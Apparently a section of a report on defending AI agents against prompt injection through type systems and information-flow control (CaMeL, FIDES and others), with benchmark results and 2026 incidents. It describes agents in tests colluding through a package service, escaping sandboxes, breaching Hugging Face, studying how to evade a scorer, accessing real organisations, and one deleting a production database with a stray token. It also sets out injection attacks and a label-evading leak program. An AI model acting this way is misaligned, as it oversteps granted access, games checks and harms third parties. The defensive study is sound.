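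Zhou and colleagues also prove that any guarantee a language's type system makes for ordinary programs still holds when agents write parts of them, provided the compiler checks those parts first. The proof adds no new guarantees, so its value depends on what the language could already enforce.

The ELBA system adds run-time checks for policies that depend on facts known only as the program runs. For example, a program gets a capability for one folder and can narrow it to a file inside. The compiler ensures that the program presents such a capability, not just a file name. But a file can be a link to another place on the disk, so ELBA follows any links when the program runs and refuses access if they lead outside the folder. ELBA can also use an existing Haskell library that labels data by source and blocks actions based on what the program has read so far.

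The three systems therefore divide the work between the compiler and later checks roughly as follows:

| Question | System | When it is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code use only functions and capabilities in its scope? | all three | before running |
| Could a temporary capability outlive its block? | TACIT, LACUNA | before running |
| Could a function that handles wrapped data have effects? | TACIT, LACUNA | before running |
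| Did a bibliography entry come from DBLP? | ELBA | before running |
| Is this file inside the permitted folder? | TACIT, ELBA | while running |
| Is this web address on the allowlist? | TACIT | while running |
| Does what the program has read rule out this message? | ELBA | while running |

Checking a program before it runs covers every input the program could receive, and a rejected program does no harm and leaves no work half-finished. A run-time check can use the actual file or message, but it may stop a program after some of its actions have taken effect.

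In ELBA's tests on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, four recent models completed between 14 and 18 tasks without strict policies and only 8 to 10 with them. The policies reduce an agent's rights after it reads untrusted text, which also blocks some legitimate work.

All four models resisted AgentDojo's ordinary attacks even without the policies, so Zhou and colleagues devised a harsher test. They changed ELBA so that whenever a sub-agent read an injection, the attacker's text replaced its instructions entirely, and the model's own resistance no longer helped. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. AgentDojo's scoring program did flag 29 runs in which an agent opened a particular web page, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed them all and found no violation. This test provides better evidence than one with fixed attacks,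 because a cleverer injection could hardly do more than take over the sub-agent completely.

### What the compiler takes on trust

All these guarantees depend on the compiler being correct. In *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a thread on Scala's user forum, a user reported that the capture checker had accepted code that let a capability escape. Odersky wrote a fix. The user found the fault by accident, but an agent that gets an error message after every failed attempt could search for such faults systematically.

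Odersky and colleagues reply that machine-checked proofs already cover the theory behind capture checking, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet extended the argument to safe mode, the restricted form of Scala that agents must use. Scala's documentation page *Safe Mode* lists what the mode forbids, including features that would let a program disguise a value's type and so hide its capabilities. Both capture checking and safe mode are still experimental. According to lampepfl's guide, *TACIT*, TACIT for now searches the agent's code for forbidden text patterns, which is cruder than checking types.

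The libraries must also be trusted. A programmer can mark a library as safe with the annotation `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then lets agents call it without checking its implementation. Scala's documentation gives the example of a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message. If the programmer forgot this step, the compiler would still accept the library. Pure functions can also leak a little information through their running time, which Odersky and colleagues exclude from their guarantee.

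Somebody also has to decide what is secret. TACIT wraps only files from folders that an administrator has listed, so it treats an API key saved anywhere else as ordinary text. But listing every folder would restrict the agent too much. *Safe Scala an introduction*, a guide to the approach by the software company VirtusLab, warns that agents lose much of their usefulness if too many files and emails are off limits. The trusted model reduces this loss, but it has to be good enough to read the restricted material in the agent's place.

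Most existing tools have no such types. Odersky and colleagues say that the shared part of TACIT is only about 1,000 lines of Scala, and that describing the tools for a new field takes a few hundred more, about as long as the descriptions agents use now. An agent can draft the new descriptions for a person to review. The types don't cover outside programs that the agent starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox. An administrator also has to switch off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web, because the agent could use them to bypass TACIT.

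Type checking also can't stop an agent from paying a forged bill. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has changed the account number there, a correctly typed program will pay the attacker, even if the bill contains no instructions for a model. In TACIT's version of the AgentDojo bank, the payment function takes the recipient as plain text, so it accepts the attacker's account number. A stricter `AccountNumber` type would reject a date or a malformed number, but it would still accept the attacker's number, which is well formed and belongs to a real account.

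Odersky and colleagues argue that a harmful injection must either send private data somewhere unauthorised or trigger a capability the agent doesn't have. The forged bill does neither, because the agent pays it using a right it already has. They say elsewhere, though, that TACIT doesn't try to ensure correct results, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in LACUNA, writing that "Well-typed is not correct".

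Richer types could narrow this gap. Zhao and colleagues suggest refinement types, which attach a condition to a value, such as a payment being below £500. The method Zhou and colleagues use for bibliographies would also work for payees. The company could define a type that only its supplier register can produce, and make the payment function accept only that type. A number copied from an email would then fail the type check, much as it fails AgentCap's check on sources, and the compiler would catch it before the program made any payments. The compiler would still accept a payment to the wrong supplier on the register.

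## The case for tracking where information goes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The assistant needs one tool to read mail and another to send it. If one of the emails contains an instruction to send the newest message in the mailbox to an outsider, the assistant can follow it with the same two tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for information-flow control, which labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go.

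A limit on actions can't easily separate the task from the attack, because both consist of reading mail and then sending some. The two differ in which text prompted the sending, what the message contains and who receives it. AgentCap's check on where a payment's recipient came from and TACIT's wrapper for secret files use this kind of information, but only for a few selected values. Two leading systems, CaMeL and FIDES, track it for everything the agent handles.

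### Labels and the lattice rule

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, which makes it trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label records who may see it, which in the simplest scheme makes it public or secret. Together they give four combinations:

| Label | Example | Where the data may go |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | the user's request | anywhere |
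| untrusted, public | a supplier's web page | places that accept untrusted data |
| trusted, secret | the company's bank balance | places that accept secret data |
| untrusted, secret | a note that draws on the web page and the balance | only places that accept both untrusted and secret data |

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published the standard rule for such labels in 1976. The labels form a lattice, an ordering from less to more restrictive, and data may move only to a label that is equally or more restrictive. Secret data therefore may not go onto a public web page, though a secret report may include public data. The same rule allows trusted data into an untrusted document but prevents untrusted data from determining a payment.

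When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label on each side. Costa and colleagues write this operation, called a join, as ⊔. For the note in the last row:

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

Practical systems often label data with a list of permitted readers instead of a level such as "secret". If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them. A text that combines two public facts is still labeled public, even if together they reveal something secret.

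The rule doesn't depend on whether a text looks malicious, so better wording doesn't help an attacker. But it is hard to apply to a language model. Software can track which inputs went into which result in an ordinary program, but nobody can reliably do that inside a model. The safe course is to label everything the model writes with the join of the labels on everything it has read. Once the agent has read one email from a stranger, all its later decisions therefore count as untrusted.

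### CaMeL's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, so it can have the runtime display a summary it has not read.

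Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design in 2025. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead, and the document goes there even though the privileged model never read the notes.

Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), closes the gap by tracking each value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

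1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is software that runs a program step by step, carries out the program. It calls the tools and the quarantined model as needed.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording its source and who may read it. A value that the program computes from others inherits their tags.
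4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the tool's policy to the arguments and their tags. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities because they determine what the program may do with each value, such as whom it may send the value to. In the classical sense, from Dennis and Van Horn's system, a capability gives its holder the right to use a resource, whereas a CaMeL tag only supplies facts for a policy to use. In both systems, software outside the program's control keeps the capabilities, so the program can't forge one.

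The policies are ordinary Python functions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises them for judging each call without regard to what happened earlier. A rule that allows payments only after a manager's approval would therefore need an addition to the system.

### The invoice assistant under CaMeL

On Tuesday, the user wants a summary of the invoices. The privileged model might write this program:

```
emails = search_inbox("invoice")
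summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these invoices", emails)
show_user(summary)
```

As with TACIT's trusted model, a stranger's email could distort the summary but not trigger a payment, because the program contains no payment call and the email can't add one. This design comes closer than AgentCap's fixed policy to granting authority with each request, because the request determines which actions are possible.

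On Monday, the user wants the bills paid, so the program has to include payments:

```
for email in search_inbox("invoice"):
    bill = ask_quarantined("Find the account and amount", email)
    send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The account number comes from an email, so it is tagged as untrusted. If the policy for `send_money` requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops the payment or asks the user to approve it. Like AgentCap's check, this policy also affects payments for genuine invoices. Under a strict reading of the lattice rule, even an account number looked up in the company's supplier register would be untrusted, because the supplier's name came from the email. For that number to count as trusted, somebody has to decide that any entry in the register is an acceptable payee, no matter who chose it.

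*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts CaMeL's reported completion rate on AgentDojo at 67% as of mid-2025. Two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). In one, the user told the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the bill was forged. CaMeL's developers consider this outside the threats the system addresses. The other attack succeeded through a quoted hotel review, which also caused TACIT's only failure.

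### How FIDES decides when to block a call

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model picks one tool call at a time. It maintains a label for the whole conversation, initially "trusted and public".

When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's label with the conversation's. If the field's label is more restrictive, FIDES stores the contents in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it, and the conversation stays trusted. The model can also read the contents, but then the conversation takes on their label.

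FIDES checks each call against the tool's policy before the call runs. The policies build on two rules:

- A tool with serious consequences, such as one that makes payments, runs only if the model chose it in a trusted conversation and its arguments are trusted.
- A tool that sends data out runs only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

The rule about recipients limits what an agent can leak after an injection hijacks it, but doesn't prevent the hijacking. A developer can require an action to satisfy both rules, or allow it if it satisfies either one. The second option lets a user deliberately send a secret to a new person, provided no untrusted text has entered the conversation.

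Some tasks depend on information in untrusted text. For example, a user might ask the agent to book a meeting only if an email requests one. FIDES can have the quarantined model read the email and restrict its answer to yes or no. An attacker could change the answer but couldn't fit a new instruction into it, so a policy may treat it more leniently than free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its policies, AgentDojo's scoring program counted three attacks as successful, but the researchers inspected them and found that none had succeeded. When they turned off the policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the model could open a variable and continue as before.

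The next table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data recovers part of the loss in three of the four settings, but the loss is still about 46 percentage points in banking and Slack. Many of the banking failures were by design, since those tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or read untrusted data unnecessarily. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

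### The release in Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report that is secretly meant to make the agent read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment.

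In this example, the developer has turned off the automatic hiding of untrusted text, so the model reads the attacker's instructions and may obey them. FIDES lets it read the password file, but the file is private, which makes the conversation private too. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file, FIDES would have blocked the write because the file-writing tool doesn't accept untrusted data.

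Developers have to label their own data sources. FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label a mail reader, a stranger's email counts as trusted. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

### Later tests of CaMeL

Other researchers have confirmed that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in these tests, but their versions completed far fewer tasks than the original 67%:

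| Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026), all four AgentDojo settings | 0 of 629 | 29.9% without an attack, 31.0% under attack |
| Garby and colleagues, AgentDojo banking | none in the completed runs | 37.5% without an attack |
| Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, 40 new cases | 1 of 40 | 27.5% under attack |

People with competing systems ran the first two tests, and the SecureClaw test ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which may have caused some tasks to fail. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's policy checks were a more important cause of failure. CaMeL completed about twice as many banking tasks with the checks turned off, so in that setting the policies caused more failures than the split between two models did.

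Many attacks fail because they need a tool or file that the user's task would never involve. This is true of 97 of the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, and a plan based only on the user's request defeats these without any labels. Labels matter for the other 47 pairs, in which the plan already contains what the attacker needs.

Their own agent, Randori, keeps its checks on but lets the plan include a step called endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. The model decides where to endorse data before it reads any. Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the attacker had replaced a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. Without endorsement, these attacks failed, but the agent also couldn't pay genuine bills from files.

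In November 2026, Chang and colleagues tested whether attackers could still get past a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They ran it on 40 cases picked from AgentDojo's office tasks, and it resisted every attack and completed every task without any added defence. They then had another model rewrite the cases so that each attack stayed on the user's topic, depended on a condition and changed only the content of an action or answer. Such an attack might make an agent report an invoice total of $50 instead of $500.

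Seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) succeeded against the undefended model and one (2.5%) succeeded against CaMeL, the lowest figure for any defence in the test. Three succeeded against PromptArmor, which has a model delete suspicious instructions from incoming text, but it completed 36 of the 40 tasks, while CaMeL completed 11. These results favour the filter, but they come from attacks that weren't tailored to the defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had already shown that a similar filter could stop every attack in a fixed set but no longer did so once attackers adapted.

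### CaMeL with several agents

Even if the invoice assistant and the finance sub-agent each run CaMeL, an email can take over the sub-agent. The assistant treats the email as untrusted, but it may copy part of it into a message asking the sub-agent to make a payment. The sub-agent treats that message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the attacker's words as trusted instructions.

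In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this failure in October with three agents. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent read the database, where the attacker had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to a notification agent, which also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

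Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can pass to tools but can't read. The data keeps its tags as it moves between agents.

The researchers tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs had crossed between agents in the way described above. The researchers used no policies on tool arguments, so these figures show only the effect of separating plans from data. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the particular attacks tested and that stronger, adaptive ones might still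 succeed.

On another set of tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

### When labels spread

Labels only become more restrictive as data moves through a system. Eventually everything carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". The system must then either block most actions or allow actions its rules forbid.

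*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent this. It simulates over 9,000 random tasks, each with 4 to 20 tool calls, without using a language model. Some calls introduce a sensitive label, which then passes to every agent that receives or relays the data. The paper measures the share of calls that introduce the label or run under it.

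Direct links between agents reduced the spread, because data didn't have to pass through intermediaries. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over the ideal arrangement. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them both helped, though more agents can mean many more links to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their measure probably overstates the practical harm, since many calls are still allowed under a sensitive label.

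Tracking influence more precisely can limit the spread. *RTBAS* (2025) describes a system that selects the data relevant to the next step and removes the rest from the model's input, so the removed data's labels needn't carry over. It reports that the system blocked every policy violation on AgentDojo, with less than a 2% loss of utility under attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input.

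Another approach is for the agent to ask the user for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparisons are unfair to information-flow control because they test a protected agent that gets no human help against an unprotected agent that may do anything. In practice, many agents ask the user before every consequential action, while an agent with information-flow labels needs to ask only when a call would break a policy.

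Prudentia adds to FIDES a planner that knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks.

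This is a good answer to the complaint that labels make agents useless, but the experiment had no real users. Kolluri and colleagues instead assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, whereas real users may click "allow" without reading, as NIST warns. Endorsement also makes a mistake more serious, because a user who endorses an email endorses any instruction hidden in it. Prudentia has no equivalent step for making secret data public, because whether a secret may be released depends too much on the situation.

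### Plans made in advance

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan every step in advance. Its program can choose a branch based on what a tool returns, but only from those the model has already written. This suits a request like "summarise the invoices" better than "sort out the problem with this supplier", where each discovery may change what to do next.

Operating a computer through its screen is an extreme case, because windows and error messages can appear unpredictably. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such work averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans.

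A model may also write a plan so flexible that it no longer restricts anything. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task that required following a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model fixed its plan in advance, as CaMeL requires, but the plan was a loop with a branch for every tool, and it carried out whatever instructions the file contained. An attacker who controlled the file could choose the actions, and two attacks succeeded this way.

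FIDES does not need a complete plan because it lets the model open variables as it goes, but doing so makes the conversation more restricted. Results from Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that better models lose less from planning ahead.

### Leaks through the choice of step

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose the invoice assistant asks a supplier for more time only when the company's balance is below £10,000. The email needn't mention the balance, but a supplier who knows the rule can work out that the company is short of money. Tallam and Miller point to a similar leak through repetition. If a program contacts a website once for each unpaid invoice, the site's owner can work out the number of unpaid invoices by counting the requests.

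CaMeL catches simple versions of this. If a program sends an email inside a test on a secret balance, the interpreter treats the sending as dependent on the secret and blocks it. Garby and colleagues show that a less direct program gets through. This one works on the same principle:

```
rich = True
poor = True
if balance > 10000:
    poor = False
if poor:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "They have money")
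```

If the balance is above £10,000, the program sets `poor` to false, and CaMeL marks `poor` as secret. The program then skips the line that changes `rich`, so `rich` stays true and public. If the balance is lower, the program skips the line that changes `poor`, so `poor` stays public, and `rich` becomes false but stays public too. In both cases `rich` reveals whether the balance is above £10,000, yet it is tagged public. CaMeL misses this leak because it updates tags only for the lines that run.

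CaMeL's retry mechanism allows a larger leak. Whether a policy blocks a call can depend on a secret, and the part of the system that retries blocked programs doesn't track labels, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one yes-or-no answer at a time. An outsider would have trouble exploiting either leak against a single agent, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the outsider's text. The danger is greater if that text can reach the privileged model, as it did between the agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test.

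FIDES deliberately leaves most of these leaks open. Costa and colleagues reason that full protection would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 400 scenarios built to evaluate a rival tracker. FIDES missed 23 of 40 leaks through control flow, meaning the choice of which steps to run. It also flagged 94 of 140 harmless cases where the data had not influenced the outcome. The scenarios may favour the rival, but both kinds of error fit FIDES's design, which tracks labels rather than actual influence.

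Garby and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee through a small programming language called LLMbda. They proved that secret inputs can't affect what an outsider sees, whatever program the model writes, and checked the proof by computer. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from whether a program finishes. It also assumes that developers label every source correctly and that the plan doesn't mark data as trusted when it shouldn't. They have tested Randori, the agent written in LLMbda, only on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

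## Do these controls hold when an agent finds a route nobody intended?

Every control in the earlier sections, from a firewall to AgentCap's gateway, acts only on requests that reach it. In 2026, agents being tested at three AI companies got into systems that their testers believed were inaccessible to them.

When an agent gets past a perimeter by a route nobody intended, one explanation is that somebody misconfigured the perimeter, and a properly built one would have held. Another is that even a well-built perimeter fails against agents that search for routes, because it lets a caller try anything its permissions allow, and a persistent caller will eventually find something the designer overlooked. The first explanation implies that companies should audit their firewalls and accounts, and the second that they should stop giving agents standing access.

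### How harmless permissions join up

Suppose the invoice assistant's sandbox can contact an internal package service, which downloads software libraries from the internet for programs without internet access. The sandbox also contains an old project folder with a token that a developer created to test payments. The token belongs to an account with the "accounts clerk" role, which covers every kind of payment.

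Each of these decisions was reasonable, because programs need libraries, the developer needed to run a test, and clerks pay many kinds of bills. Nobody decided that the invoice assistant should be able to pay anyone. But if a flaw in the package service makes it forward other requests too, the assistant can use it to send the token to the bank, which will then make the payment.

Reviewers can miss such a path because they usually check the service, the token and the role separately. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares the year's incidents, recommends examining what an agent can reach by combining all three. This takes a lot of work, since twenty permitted services and thirty stray credentials already make 600 pairs.

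Agents also create stray credentials. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) reports that a coding agent saved passwords and keys along with its users' standing approvals, and that some of these credentials ended up in public code repositories. Udinmwen's *'I leaked secrets'* (2026) describes another case, from November, in which a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, searched the settings stored on the whole computer, and leaked live passwords.

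### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious incident began in a test called ExploitGym, in which agents find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. They could get software through Artifactory, an internal package service with internet access. Agents on different tasks were not supposed to communicate.

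The agents got past this boundary in stages. In May, agents in training started leaving files in Artifactory for one another. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given many runs the same credential, which allowed them to write files. Agents then found flaws that let them send internet requests through Artifactory and, in June, gain administrator rights over it. On 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It also removed the shared credential from new runs, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out through the rebuilt service.

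The agents found login credentials on the internet that belonged to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in the company's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator rights over a cluster of machines. Other agents became administrators of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

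Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages. They counted 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents could already produce the test's answers by cheating, and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program might catch them. OpenAI's version of the program didn't include the check they were guarding against.

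Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, made the connection the next day and stopped the tests. It reports no effect on its customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, and staff who investigated an alert on 27 June decided that the test could continue.

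Much of this supports the configuration explanation. Many runs shared a credential that could write files, the package service could contact addresses unrelated to packages, and testing resumed before anyone understood how the agents had cooperated. But the agents also found several flaws that nobody knew about, which an administrator could not have corrected in advance.

The number of agents also matters. Suppose each attempt to escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is

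1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

To keep that chance at 1%, a designer would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about 1 in 120,000. Real attempts are not independent, and these agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. The agents also had a reason to keep looking, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

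### Tests on an open network

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic ran the tests with an outside company, Irregular. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

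The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had an open internet connection. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), attributes this to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". The models had no barrier to get past, and Anthropic had turned off their usual cybersecurity safeguards for the test. When the models came across real systems, they treated these as part of the exercise.

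Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, notes that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The research model stopped, according to Raftari. In another incident, a model published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers worldwide use.

Anthropic's review found six affected runs among 141,006. That total includes runs that may have had no open connection, so the ratio doesn't measure how often a model with one will attack real systems. The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September after examining sessions the review had left out.

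Google's Gemini had a similar problem in May, also in a test by Irregular. Google has published no technical report, so Raftari's account relies on press reports and statements. In that account, the test environment was meant to be closed but had an internet connection. Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations, by guessing a password in one case and using publicly exposed credentials in the others. Google said that the organisations were notified, that Gemini had mistaken the sites for part of the test, and that it stopped in all three cases, but by then it had already gained access.

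The Anthropic and Google cases fit the configuration explanation well, since a working firewall would have blocked every connection. A test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to explain that way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which the model used for a series of unauthorised actions. The network boundary allowed the access its designers had chosen, and that access was enough for the model to take those actions.

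### A domain token that could delete a database

The same kind of failure can happen during ordinary work, without a hacking test or an attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to the founder's account in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent, a Cursor product running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

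The agent needed a token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. The founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it.

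PocketOS had to run on a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. The agent had used an API that lacked this delay, and Railway has since added it.

Crane complains that Railway gave no warning of how powerful the token was. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for Railway, Abdelwahab replies that the company offered narrower tokens but concedes that it had not made the choice obvious. This was a configuration error that the product made easy to make. A company with hundreds of tokens will probably have similar errors.

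### Would narrower grants have stopped them?

A capability system could have replaced the broad access in these cases with grants each limited to one agent, one session and one resource. The table gives a judgement for each decisive step, assuming the service receiving the request enforces such grants.

| Step | Would the grant have stopped it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave files for one another | Yes | A right to read certain packages doesn't include writing files. |
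| Artifactory sends their requests to the internet | No | The service was flawed and used its own network access. |
| Agents log in with Hugging Face users' tokens | Yes | The tokens would not work for anyone else. |
| Agents exploit flaws in Hugging Face's servers | No | Narrower rights for each server could only have limited the damage. |
| Claude models attack real organisations | Perhaps | The targets would have had to require grants, or a sandbox would have had to block direct connections. |
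| Gemini logs in with exposed credentials | Yes | The credentials would not work for Gemini. |
| Gemini guesses a password | Yes | Nobody can feasibly guess a properly made capability. |
| Cursor's agent deletes the database | Yes | A right to manage domains doesn't include deleting storage. |

PocketOS provides the clearest support for capabilities. A token that expired at the end of the session would have been useless by the time the agent found it, and the agent could not have used one that worked only for the program Crane made it for. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes might not have been enough. They limit access to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging or production. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, a token for that environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the production database, so the token also needed a limit on operations.

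OpenAI ran Artifactory itself, so it could have withheld write access on its own. The other cases with a "yes" depended on outside services, because Hugging Face and the organisations that Gemini accessed would have had to bind their users' credentials to particular holders. Until most services do this, a company that tests agents has to assume that any password the agents find will work.

The Anthropic case also shows the danger of identifying a target by name. In one of its tests, as in one of Gemini's, the fictional target had the same name as a real organisation. An agent with only a name and an open network can look up the name and reach the real company. A capability would instead refer to one particular simulated machine, whatever its name. But this helps only if the agent can't connect to anything else, and a program on an open network normally can. An AgentCap-style gateway would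 therefore have needed the sealed sandbox that was missing.

Raftari proposes a check that would cover this gap. Before a test, the people responsible sign a list of permitted actions *A* and permitted targets *W*. A component outside the agent's control then evaluates each action *a* on a target *r*:

Allow(*a*) = [*a* ∈ *A*] × [*r* ∈ *W*] × [risk(*a*) < *τ*] × [authorisation still valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false, so one failed condition blocks the action. The limit *τ* is the highest risk that the testers accept. In Gemini's case, the real organisations would not have been in *W*, so the check would have refused the login, whereas Gemini "stopped" only after logging in. However, the check can block only connections that pass through it.

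### The component that everyone has to trust

Artifactory was a confused deputy. It had permission to contact the internet, and agents without that permission got it to do so on their behalf. In July, after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, agents rebuilt their message system using requests that Artifactory accepted without a credential. Better tokens would therefore not have stopped those requests.

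If OpenAI had put a capability gateway in Artifactory's place, a flaw in the gateway could have had the same result. Signed tokens add another risk, because anyone who obtains the signing key can forge them. In July, agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign its credentials and made themselves new administrator credentials. AgentCap also depends on a signing key, and anyone who stole it could issue valid capabilities for any tool in the system.

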